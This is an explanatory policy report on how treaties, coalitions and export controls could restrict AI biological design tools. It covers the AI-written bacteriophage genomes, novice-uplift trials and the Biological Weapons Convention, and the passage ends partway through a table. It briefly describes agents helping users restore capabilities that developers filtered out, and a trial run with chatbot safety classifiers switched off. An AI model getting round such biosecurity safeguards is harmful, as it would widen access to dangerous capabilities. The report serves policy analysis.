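# Treaties, coalitions and export controls for restricting AI biological design tools

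## Biological design tools and the ways states could restrict them

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules or genomes. Scientists use these tools to find medicines, plan vaccines and engineer enzymes. The tools are dual-use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A model that helps a laboratory design a therapeutic protein could help someone else design a harmful one. States that want to restrict hazardous uses have three broad legal options: negotiate a treaty meant for every country, negotiate one among a smaller group of willing countries, or control exports under their national laws.

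Terminology for these tools is still unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, uses "biological tools" as an umbrella term that also covers "biological AI models" and "biological foundation models".

### What the models take in and put out

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, and a genome as a much longer string in the four letters of DNA. A model trained on millions of these strings learns the patterns in them. A user can then pose problems in the same notation and receive the output as a computer file. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, describes typical uses. The user enters the site on a protein where a drug should attach, and the model returns an amino-acid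 sequence that should fold into something that binds there. Or the user enters a viral sequence, and the model predicts how transmissible or drug-resistant the virus is. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation, is among the larger models. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA, and it can write sequences on the scale of a million letters, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

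A general chatbot uses ordinary language to explain things, summarise papers and find mistakes in plans, and the biosecurity worry is that it gives people knowledge they lacked. A biological design tool produces a design without explaining it, so its user must already know what to ask for and what to do with the result. The difference matters to regulators because a developer can train a chatbot to refuse a request, whereas a protein or genome model, as Chan and colleagues point out, cannot recognise its user's intent or refuse anything. In Epoch AI's database, 95% of the frontier language models had documented safeguards of some kind, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

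AI agents, which are chatbot models equipped to plan and to run other software, are weakening this distinction. Many advanced biological tools need a user who can choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output, and the Frontier Model Forum expects agents to take over much of that work. In 2026 RAND, a US research institute, tested how well seven leading agents chose a suitable tool for a given task, and ran case studies of how they handled two tools. The Frontier Model Forum takes the results as evidence that agents can already manage the first steps of that work.

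Writers usually distinguish two dangers: that AI lets less skilled people do what experts can do now, and that it lets experts do something worse than anyone can do now. Researchers have used genome models to write complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. As of September 2026, though, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which a laboratory had built and confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI.

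### From data to a physical agent

Getting from a database to a dangerous organism takes many steps, which different people control. Laboratories sequence organisms, measure what proteins do, and deposit the results in databases, most of them public. A developer trains a model on those data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. The developer then publishes the weights, keeps them on a server that users can access online, or keeps them private. A user generates a design and either orders the matching DNA from a company that makes it chemically or makes it on a benchtop machine. This step turns the design into a molecule, but someone still has to get it working inside a cell, test it, correct it and produce it in quantity.

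Most amateurs would fail at the laboratory stage. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks related to virology, some with the help of mid-2025 language models. The models did not significantly improve completion. In a separate study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The two studies measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both suggest that AI has so far helped more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) developed with an international group of scientists and policy specialists, acknowledges that building an engineered virus from an AI design is "not trivial" but adds that the barriers keep falling.

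A rule could apply at any of these steps. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 possible measures across them. The table groups the main ones by where they would apply.

| Control point | Who holds it | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Laboratories, database operators, funders | Review of experiments that would generate hazardous data; data exclusion; signed terms of use |
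| Training | Universities, institutes, companies | A licence to train high-risk models; tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Release of weights | Developers, hosting sites, journals | A risk assessment before publication; no publication for some models |
| Access | Developers, cloud providers | Managed access; logs of use; power to cut a user off |
| Export | Exporters and national licensing offices | A licence before a listed model or its weights go abroad |
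| Synthesis | DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop machines | Synthesis screening; records of orders |
| Laboratory work | Laboratories, funders | Safety review; human approval of critical steps in automated work |

Data exclusion means leaving hazardous biological data out of a model's training set so that the model performs poorly on it. Managed access means giving a model or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material ships.

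These points depend on one another, and the release of weights matters most. Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify, and in practice no one can recall them. Once they are published, there is no server on which to check identities or keep logs. States can then intervene only at synthesis or in the laboratory, where the rules no longer concern AI. Moulange and colleagues thought development was a poor stage at which to intervene because harmful and harmless models are so hard to tell apart. Most of the seven measures they favoured apply later, including controlled access, identity checks on customers and synthesis screening. None of the 25 measures they considered is a treaty. Their list includes export control, with the caveat that US and EU rules exempt most software that is already public.

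### Three routes and what each can bind

A universal treaty is open to all states and aims for all of them to join. The Biological Weapons Convention is the existing universal treaty in this field. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. To avoid this, willing states can negotiate a coalition treaty outside a consensus forum, or adopt one by vote, and leave it open for others to join. Several such treaties came out of humanitarian disarmament, an approach that seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, usually with civil society and affected states in a leading role.

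States generally adopt a treaty's text, meaning they settle its wording, with the consent of all who took part in drafting it. An international conference can also adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, according to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. A state that signs shows support for the text but is not bound by it if ratification is still to come. Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed consents to be bound, usually after approval at home. A treaty enters into force when it becomes law between the states that have consented, often once a fixed number have done so. Some treaties also require consent from particular kinds of state, which can make the treaty more useful once it takes effect but can also prevent it from taking effect.

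A treaty of this kind binds only the states that join it, however large the majority that votes for it. It doesn't bind companies or universities directly, so member governments have to pass laws for the developers, laboratories and DNA suppliers on their territory. A treaty could therefore cover every row of the table within those countries, including work that never crosses a border, but only as well as each government enforces it.

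Under export controls, a government lists sensitive goods, software and technical information, and exporters need a licence for each transfer of a listed item to a foreign recipient. These controls mostly don't restrict domestic use, and a government can adopt them without a treaty. Governments that want their lists to match can form a supplier group, where they agree informally on which goods and technology need an export licence. The Australia Group does this for biology and chemistry. Members can act quickly because they change their own national rules, but states outside the group have no obligation to follow.

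Whichever route they choose, states have to decide what to prohibit and how to detect breaches. They could define the scope with a general-purpose criterion, which prohibits everything in a field except what is held for permitted purposes. This suits dual-use models, because the same file can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. However, purpose is hard to observe, so such a rule depends heavily on verification, the process of collecting and assessing evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. Chan and colleagues call the design of verification the central unsolved problem, and leave open whether anyone can verify a model's capabilities, given that files are much harder to account for than uranium or plutonium.

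### Four difficulties named in 2023, and how they have aged

When the EU, the UK and the US were all shaping AI rules around large language models, Moulange and colleagues gave an early explanation of why those rules would fit biological design tools badly. They named four obstacles: disagreement about which capabilities to permit, training runs too small to notice, developers scattered across non-commercial institutions, and the common practice of publishing model weights. Some of these obstacles have changed more than others as the field has grown over the past three years.

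The disagreement about which capabilities are of concern has barely narrowed. In 2023 nobody had a working definition of a biological design tool "of concern", and the closest template, a US policy listing types of worrying experiment, was disputed and under revision. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, has since addressed the question, and Chan and colleagues draw on it when they urge evaluators to concentrate on capabilities linked to large-scale harm. But Chan and colleagues also report that developers and policymakers still have no clear and consistently applied boundaries. Their own ranking shows why, since it rates protein design as a moderate risk alone and a higher one when the user can also obtain synthetic DNA or run automated equipment. If the danger lies in the combination, a treaty annex listing forbidden models will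 miss part of it.

Computing power was the most popular target for AI controls in 2023, since training a leading language model takes thousands of specialised chips that a government can track. Biological models can need far less. RoseTTAFold, a widely used protein-structure model, was trained on eight chips in four weeks. Moulange and colleagues put the cost at about US$10,000 and the computation at no more than 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/270 of the reporting threshold for biological models in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The largest biological models now exceed that threshold. Where Epoch AI could find figures, training runs ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, and a run at the top of that range costs millions of dollars. A compute rule would therefore now cover some models but still miss most of them. Epoch AI also judges that the supply and quality of data hold the field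 back more than computing power does. About one in five models in its database is an existing model that someone has trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which takes far less computation than training a new one.

Universities still produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological design tools, and a 2025 index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe counted 1,107 tools across 76 countries. Moulange and colleagues (2023) had warned that such a spread makes compliance costly to track and encourages developers to work wherever the rules are loosest. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, seem to accept the point for Britain, since they propose a regulator for the most advanced AI but defensive measures for biological design tools. Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable than in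 the field at large, and the United States and China together account for most of Epoch AI's whole database. The database has incomplete information on developers and covers little of what drug companies build in-house. Even so, a regime aimed only at the leading models would have fewer institutions to deal with than the 2023 paper implied, but a coalition that included neither the United States nor China would leave most development outside its rules.

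Open weights remain the hardest of the four to address, though they are less common than their reputation suggests. Epoch AI found published weights for about 23% of models, but 46% share their training data, 58% share the code needed to run them, and under 4% are available only through a controlled interface. According to Chan and colleagues, the 2025 index found that 61.5% of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open, and that a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how freely people could obtain it. Excluding data from training offers only partial protection once weights are public, because others can train the missing capability back in, at least to a degree.

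The 2023 paper predicted that language models would make biological tools easier to use, but it included less about how capable AI agents might affect the restrictions themselves. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may come to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help a user restore what a developer filtered out. It also warns that safeguards built into a single biological tool are unlikely to hold on their own. This is partly a forecast, but if it is right, withholding one model's weights delays access to its capabilities for less time than it used to. Regulators could then also target the agents, since the most capable ones come from a few large companies that can monitor use and refuse requests, as long as they keep the agents' weights private.

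## AI-designed bacteriophage genomes: benefit and hazard from one tool

In August 2026 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the first complete AI-written genomes that worked in a laboratory. The genomes were those of bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. The result raised hopes for new medicines and prompted a call for restrictions, published in the same issue of the journal.

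### Sixteen working viruses

King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, asked whether a genome language model, one trained on DNA, could write a whole genome. Earlier designs had contained only a few genetic parts. The team used ΦX174 as its template, a phage that biologists have studied for close to a century. Its genome has only about 5,400 letters and 11 genes, but the parts of such a virus depend so closely on one another that a single wrong letter can stop it from working.

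Two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, generated the candidate genomes. Zimmer (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that there were 700,000 candidates and that the scientists pursued only those that looked most likely to succeed. They made DNA for 285 designs, 16 of which produced viable viruses. These viruses varied considerably in how fast they killed bacteria, and at least one outcompeted ΦX174 when the two infected the same culture.

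The team also tested the new phages on two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. Neither ΦX174 alone nor a mixture of similar natural phages overcame the resistance, but a mixture of the designed phages did so in both strains. Evolution contributed to this result, because the phages that ended up infecting the resistant bacteria had recombined and mutated during the experiment. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University in New Zealand, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the original 16 phages had also acquired mutations that were not in the model's designs.

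Scientists disagree about how new these viruses are. One has a genome about 93% similar to those of known natural viruses, below the 95% threshold that some guidelines use to define a new species. Oliver Crook, an Oxford protein chemist, told Zimmer that the designs tend to be very close to natural viruses and rely on the same biology. The team had further trained its models on about 15,000 relatives of ΦX174. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous blogger with some academic background in phages, compares the result to a chatbot that has learned one famous poem and recites it with changes.

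That criticism matters for policy as well as for scientific credit. If a model can only vary viruses whose close relatives it was trained on, whoever controls the data on those relatives controls much of the capability. Controlling the data will achieve less if later models can go well beyond their training examples.

### The reply from Inglesby and Hanke

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote the commentary that *Science* ran beside the paper. Scripps News' *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* quotes their central claim that people can now compose viral genomes with AI, but that the governance to steer that ability safely does not exist.

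Inglesby and Hanke thought King's team had considered safety more deliberately than most developers do. The team had left viruses that infect people, other animals, plants and fungi out of the models' original training data. But Inglesby and Hanke were troubled that these precautions depended on the team's goodwill, and they questioned how long excluding the data would remain effective if the models were trained further on pathogen data. According to Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they considered it an open question how easily and how fully such training could reverse the exclusion.

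Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they want the law to require synthesis screening, which many DNA suppliers now do voluntarily. Kovac adds that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, and the World Health Organization might provide new oversight. They also think scientists should not use AI at all to design genomes for viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, because existing countermeasures might not contain such a virus.

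Recent American policy supports part of their complaint. In late July 2026 the US government issued new rules on high-risk life science that prohibit federal funding for "gain of function" research, which in this debate means experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) points out that the rules do not specifically address research that uses AI. The NIH told the press that they do not prohibit computer-based work unless it involves an "entity of concern". An official can easily recognise smallpox as such an entity, but Hanke told Zimmer that experts have no agreed way to judge a virus that an AI model has just invented.

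Surprise is unlikely to explain the omission. King's team posted a preliminary version of its paper in September 2025, about ten months before the rules came out, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* Allison Berke, who works on AI and security at RAND, told the magazine that American lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, said policymakers also worry that heavy regulation would stop useful research.

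### What a restriction could cost

The medical case for designing phages rests on antibiotic resistance. Kovac cites US government figures of more than 2.8 million resistant infections and 35,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctors could treat some of these infections with phages, but bacteria adapt to phages too. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses* explains that this resistance can be sudden and absolute, so researchers constantly need new phages. Jackson says suitable ones can be very hard to find in nature. Brian Hie, who led the Stanford work, expects bacteria to have more trouble resisting a mixture of genetically distinct phages than a single one. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) mentions tuberculosis and the hospital infection MRSA as possible later targets.

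No patient has benefited from AI-designed phages yet. King's team worked with a harmless laboratory strain, and Jackson writes that researchers still need to design larger phages, reliably control which bacteria they infect, and prove that they are safe and effective in people. eukaryote doubts that the work has any good implications for medicine.

Protein design is further along. Marc Güell, who runs a synthetic biology laboratory at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, points to artificial proteins that mimic the antibodies in immunotherapy and to synthetic versions of the gene-editing enzyme Cas9, which scientists are applying to genetic disorders. Doctors also already use viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and *Scientific American* describes hopes that AI will help design safer viral shells for gene therapy.

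Academic scientists would bear much of the direct burden of a restriction. CAS, an organisation that indexes scientific literature, identified 88 documents on AI genome design, of which 74 were journal articles and only eight were patents. University projects often depend on a few people with short-term funding, so they are less able than drug companies to hire someone to handle licences. Samuel King, for example, was a graduate student when he led the phage work.

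Restrictions would also hinder research more in some countries than in others. Anyone can download Evo 2 for free, and Güell's laboratory in Barcelona regularly uses the tools that Hie and his colleagues develop. If the United States had required an export licence for the model's weights, American laboratories could have kept using it while Güell's waited for permission.

A laboratory in a poorer country could lose more. If it cannot pay to train a large model, it relies on models that others give away, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* acknowledges that open release widens access to powerful research tools but makes their use harder to control. Managed access would harm such a laboratory less than no access, but a little-known institution may struggle to convince a foreign developer that its staff and purposes are legitimate. Nobody can reliably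 estimate this loss in advance, but it will matter in negotiations because the Biological Weapons Convention gives its members a right to take part in peaceful scientific exchange.

### How strong the evidence of hazard is

Several scientists think the phage result has caused too much worry. Tom Ellis, who engineers synthetic genomes at Imperial College London, calls ΦX174 the easiest genome anyone could have picked. He says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Used AI to Design New Viruses* that the virus that causes Covid has a genome six times as long, and he expects the difficulty to grow much faster than the length. In The Next Web's *‘The governance does not exist’* he describes the threat as "very overblown" compared with altering existing pathogens. Hie similarly argues that natural pathogens are the greater danger because they are easier to obtain and produce.

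This is a good argument about someone who would settle for a known disease. It is weaker against the danger Inglesby and Hanke describe, a virus that existing countermeasures cannot contain, because a known pathogen is no substitute for such a virus.

Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist also at Pompeu Fabra University, rates the risk below that of ordinary language models because scientists have to test the designs one by one and most of them fail. He also expects a shortage of data to limit future improvement. But a success rate of one in eighteen was good enough for a university team with the resources to make 285 attempts. It would discourage an amateur much more than a well-funded laboratory or a state.

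A better reason to doubt that the method would transfer easily is that the phage team had a quick and safe test. A working phage visibly kills the bacteria in a dish. No test that simple would show how an invented virus behaves in people, and a dangerous one would need many properties at once. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies judged that AI models for designing molecules still could not meet an arbitrary number of requirements together. That assessment predates the phage paper, and Berke says researchers have little sense of how quickly the capability is growing. If a model showed the beginnings of viral design, she could not say whether full capability would follow in six months or a year.

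Much of the public argument relies on a different kind of evidence, from experiments in which beginners use chatbots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, the 153-person trial that Chan and colleagues describe. Most participants were undergraduates, and they had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

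Only four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Still, nine successes are too few to show that chatbots made no difference. The main result is consistent with a chatbot group success rate anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The chatbot group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots may therefore have helped modestly, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

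*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that chatbots raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to just over 17%, so even with help they got most of the questions wrong. The 4.16 figure that Chan and colleagues cite from the study is an odds ratio, which makes the improvement sound somewhat larger than it was.

Neither study provides much evidence about biological design tools in expert hands. Hong's participants lacked practical skill, which a genome model does not supply, whereas King's team already had the skill and equipment and used the models for the designs. The tasks also differed. The novices were attempting established procedures, so even if all 153 had succeeded, the trial would have provided no evidence about whether AI can help someone invent a new virus.

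A more relevant trial would give experienced scientists a harmless design problem, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. The phage paper's test on resistant bacteria comes closer to this than the novice trials do, but it compared designed phages with natural ones, not with what the same scientists could have made using older engineering methods. Governments deciding whether to restrict design tools therefore have one impressive demonstration with a harmless virus, much informed opinion on both sides, and no direct measurement of how much the tools would add to an expert's ability to cause harm.

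### Where a rule could draw the line

King's team applied a publicly downloadable model to a virus that is harmless to people, for a purpose few people would object to. A rule should allow this experiment without allowing everything that resembles it, because someone could apply the same general approach to a more dangerous virus if the model could handle it. States could try to separate the two cases by organism, function, user or purpose.

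Organism is the simplest of these. Inglesby and Hanke use it when they single out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and King's team had drawn nearly the same line in choosing what to leave out of the training data. A regulator could inspect a developer's list of data before release without judging anyone's motives, and phage research could continue. Gene therapy is the difficult case, because the viruses that deliver genes to patients must be able to enter human cells. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) notes that a model that can design a harmless delivery virus could also design a more harmful one that escapes the immunity vaccines provide.

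An organism rule might also fail to cover some of what it is meant to restrict. Berke says it is unclear whether a model needs data on a particular kind of dangerous virus to reproduce one, or could do so after training on viral genomes in general. And the rule fits protein models poorly, since a newly designed protein may not belong to any organism.

A rule based on function would target the traits that make an agent dangerous. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose tiers of access to training data, with restrictions on data that could teach a model to make viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and treatment. This is more precise than a ban on whole groups of viruses. But a functional rule still has to specify organisms, because the value of a function depends on the host. The designed phages were useful because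 they overcame the defences of the bacteria they infected, and the same ability in a human virus would be alarming.

It also works better for data than for designs. Scientists have already measured what many natural viruses do, so a regulator can sort the results. Hanke's question applies again to a virus that has never existed, and building the virus to answer it could create the hazard the rule was meant to prevent.

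Managed access screens users rather than designs. King's team would presumably have passed any reasonable check, and the developer could have kept a record of what the team did. Evo 2's open weights rule this out for that model, though states could still require it for later ones. The people best able to misuse a design tool are also trained scientists with good laboratories, and many of them would pass vetting. This weakness matters more for design tools than for chatbots.

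Restricting work by its purpose, as a general-purpose criterion does, comes closest to what states want to forbid, but purpose is hard to verify. Officials would need records, laboratory access and staff who understand the science, and they would often be judging work that has a plausible medical explanation.

The most practical starting point for genome models is probably to leave work on phages unrestricted and manage access to models and data for viruses that infect people, animals or plants, with the strictest conditions for the functions on Bloomfield's list. Gene therapy and vaccine researchers could continue under licence, with some delay. Such a rule would do little about model weights that are already public, and it would leave open what to do about protein design. It would also need to be backed by a prohibition based on purpose, to cover licensed scientists or governments that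 use permitted tools to make a weapon.

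## The Biological Weapons Convention: a universal ban run by consensus

International law already has a prohibition based on purpose, the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It has 189 member states, and only four countries have neither signed nor ratified it. If its terms cover AI models, states could restrict biological design tools without negotiating a new treaty. But the Convention has no inspectors, and its members have struggled for decades to add to it because they decide by consensus.

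### What the articles require

Article I, the central ban, commits members never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Members also give up weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list forbidden organisms. A vaccine company may grow a dangerous bacterium in the amounts its work requires, but growing it to cause disease is unlawful.

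This is a general-purpose criterion. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) says it was drafted after American and British weapons programmes had shown the importance of airborne transmission and changed how people saw biological weapons. Barry de Vries, an international lawyer at the University of Giessen, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that the neutral wording keeps later technologies within the ban. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus whose genome an AI model wrote falls under Article I on the same terms as a natural one.

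Article III bars members from transferring the prohibited items to anyone, directly or indirectly. Members also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Article IV requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory or anywhere under its control.

In return, Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and obliges them to facilitate it. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development when they apply the Convention. *BWC Article X*, by Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, treats this as a real obligation, but the treaty leaves each state to interpret how much it must do.

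A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia took accusations against the United States and Ukraine to the Council in 2022, and the Council rejected them. De Vries considers the accusations false and notes that such claims do not lead to independent fact-finding. A complaint against any of the Council's five permanent members would also face that member's veto.

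### Whether the ban reaches a model

A lawyer arguing that Article I covers a design tool would probably start with the word "equipment". Laboratories now depend on software as much as on many of their machines, and the Convention's members have repeatedly agreed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. Governments also treat software as something that can contribute to a weapon. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes national export controls as the way states carry out Article III, and those controls cover software and technology as well as goods.

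The rest of the sentence in Article I makes this reading hard to defend, because it bans equipment "designed to use" an agent for hostile purposes, such as a sprayer built to spread one. A genome model may help someone invent an agent, but it does not use one, and the developers of a general research model did not design it for hostile purposes. Export lists do not settle the question, since a government may control more than the treaty bans. The narrower reading, under which a model is not prohibited equipment, is more convincing.

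That would not make every use of a model lawful. Article I also bans *developing* agents for hostile purposes, so a government team that used a model to design a virus for a weapon could breach the treaty before anyone made the virus. Showing that development had begun would be difficult, because the Convention does not expressly ban research and its members have not agreed where research ends and development begins. A file of hazardous designs might count as either, especially if its owner could give a plausible medical reason for it. Inspectors could compare the size of a toxin stock with what a hospital needs, but they could not judge a file by its quantity.

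If a model is not prohibited equipment, Article III's ban on transfers does not cover its weights, but the ban on assistance might cover supplying them. A government that gave a specialised model to another state it knew was building a biological weapon would find it hard to deny that it had assisted. It is harder to say whether publishing the weights for everyone counts as assistance.

The argument for treating publication as assistance relies on the words "in any way", which make no exception for help that is available to everyone. A weapons programme benefits as much from a public download as from a private transfer. If evaluators had warned a government that a model could design dangerous human viruses, and the government still allowed its release, it could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable.

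There are several arguments against a broad reading. The duty falls on states, but universities and companies publish most models, and a government that merely permits publication has not obviously assisted anyone. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is complicit in another's wrongdoing only if it knows the circumstances, and someone who posts a file online usually doesn't know who will download it. Article X favours open exchange. A broad reading would also make it hard to defend publishing pathogen genomes, which scientists have put in public databases for decades.

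The Convention bans assistance to states and international organisations but does not mention terrorist groups, which leaves another gap. Its Review Conferences, held every five years, have tried to close this gap by agreeing that Article III covers recipients at every level, including those below the state.

Releasing a general-purpose model is therefore probably not a breach, but knowingly supplying one to a weapons programme probably is. It is unclear whether a government would breach the convention by allowing a developer to publish a model that has been trained further on human viruses and has performed alarmingly in tests. Members could settle that question by agreeing how to read Article III, but they would need consensus.

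### Why the Convention has no inspectors

The 1972 treaty included no verification system. In the 1990s its members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would add one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*, under the protocol a new international organisation would regularly send inspectors to declared biological facilities and could investigate suspicious sites. By early 2001 negotiators still disagreed widely about several parts of the draft, including export controls and how extensive the visits should be.

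In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the proposed measures would not make it much easier to tell whether a country was complying, because the same equipment can produce a medicine or a weapon. He also said that site visits would endanger American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken existing export controls. Mahley did not think further drafting could fix these problems.

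Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections could be useful without catching every violation, because a government that had to declare its main facilities and expect questions about them would find a secret programme harder and riskier to run. On commercial secrets, they could point to a separate treaty under which chemical plants were already being inspected, with rules to protect confidential information. These replies answer the objection about commercial secrets better than the one about detection. A visit might reveal odd activity at a declared laboratory, but a state could do its weapons work at an undeclared site.

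The talks then stopped for everyone. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the Convention's meetings since 2006, recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) that several delegations wanted to carry on without the United States. The consensus rule prevented them. Without that rule, willing states could have finished the protocol and let others join later, though inspectors would have had no access to the United States, which has one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

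Detection has improved since then. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) mentions techniques that were not available around 2001, including open-source investigation and microbial forensics, which analyses an organism for clues to its origin. But Revill also sees a gap between what is technically possible and the positions of member states. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

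The American argument about detection is stronger for design tools than it was in 2001, because model files are much harder to find than production plants. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a laboratory that tried to turn the designs into organisms, so even a revived protocol would verify the use of design tools only indirectly.

### The Working Group and its two mechanisms

The members returned to verification in 2022, when their Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, describe a mandate of 60 working days over four years, covering seven topics:

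- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness if someone uses a biological weapon
- organisation, institutions and finance

Littlewood and Lentzos found three broad camps. China, Iran and Russia favour a single legally binding agreement like the one that failed in 2001. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union tend to oppose relying on such an agreement and prefer to improve existing measures step by step. A third, more varied group will consider either approach if it works.

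Russia has also revived proposals to define compliance by lists of pathogens and equipment and by the amounts a country holds. Littlewood and Lentzos think this cannot work under Article I, because whether an activity is lawful depends on its purpose. The same objection would apply to a treaty list of forbidden models. National officials could still use a list to decide which models to examine first, provided nobody treated unlisted models as permitted.

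The Working Group has put much of its effort into two new mechanisms. Under the plans Littlewood and Lentzos describe, a cooperation mechanism would match requests for help with money from a voluntary fund, and a steering group of up to 21 states would oversee it. A science and technology mechanism would have an advisory group open to every member, a committee of up to 30, and temporary groups for specialised questions. This mechanism would consider how new science could help or harm the Convention.

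The science mechanism matters most for design tools. The Convention currently has no standing body to assess, for example, whether a new genome model changes what a weapons programme could do. In February 2024, scientists from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste to try out such a body, using AI as the test topic. *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024) describes the exercise, and the Partnership's meeting report shows that participants discussed biological design software as well as language models. The trial showed that experts from different regions could hold this discussion, but it did not test whether governments would let a permanent body report conclusions they disliked.

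The Working Group hoped to adopt its final report at its December 2025 session, but by the end it had only reached page 21 of a 29-page draft. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, estimated that members had agreed on about half the text. Guthrie writes that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. The group adopted a short procedural report and scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026.

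When delegates met again in Geneva on 17 August 2026, Meyer cited the recent news of AI-designed viruses and warned that such capabilities could outpace governments' ability to understand and govern them. Little of the week's bargaining concerned AI directly, according to Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates spent more time on who could pay into the assistance fund, how to choose experts, and whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years.

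They nevertheless made progress. On the second day Meyer said that members had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the text. After the session the Convention's secretariat put the figure at 93.5%, including passages agreed only informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These figures overstate how close the members are to a deal. The remaining passages include some of the oldest disputes, and any member can withdraw its agreement to a paragraph if the whole report fails. The main disputes Guthrie recorded were these:

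| Issue | What members disagree about | Position when the August session closed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer controls | Whether importing states can challenge a refused export licence | One paragraph agreed, but one of its two sub-paragraphs still open |
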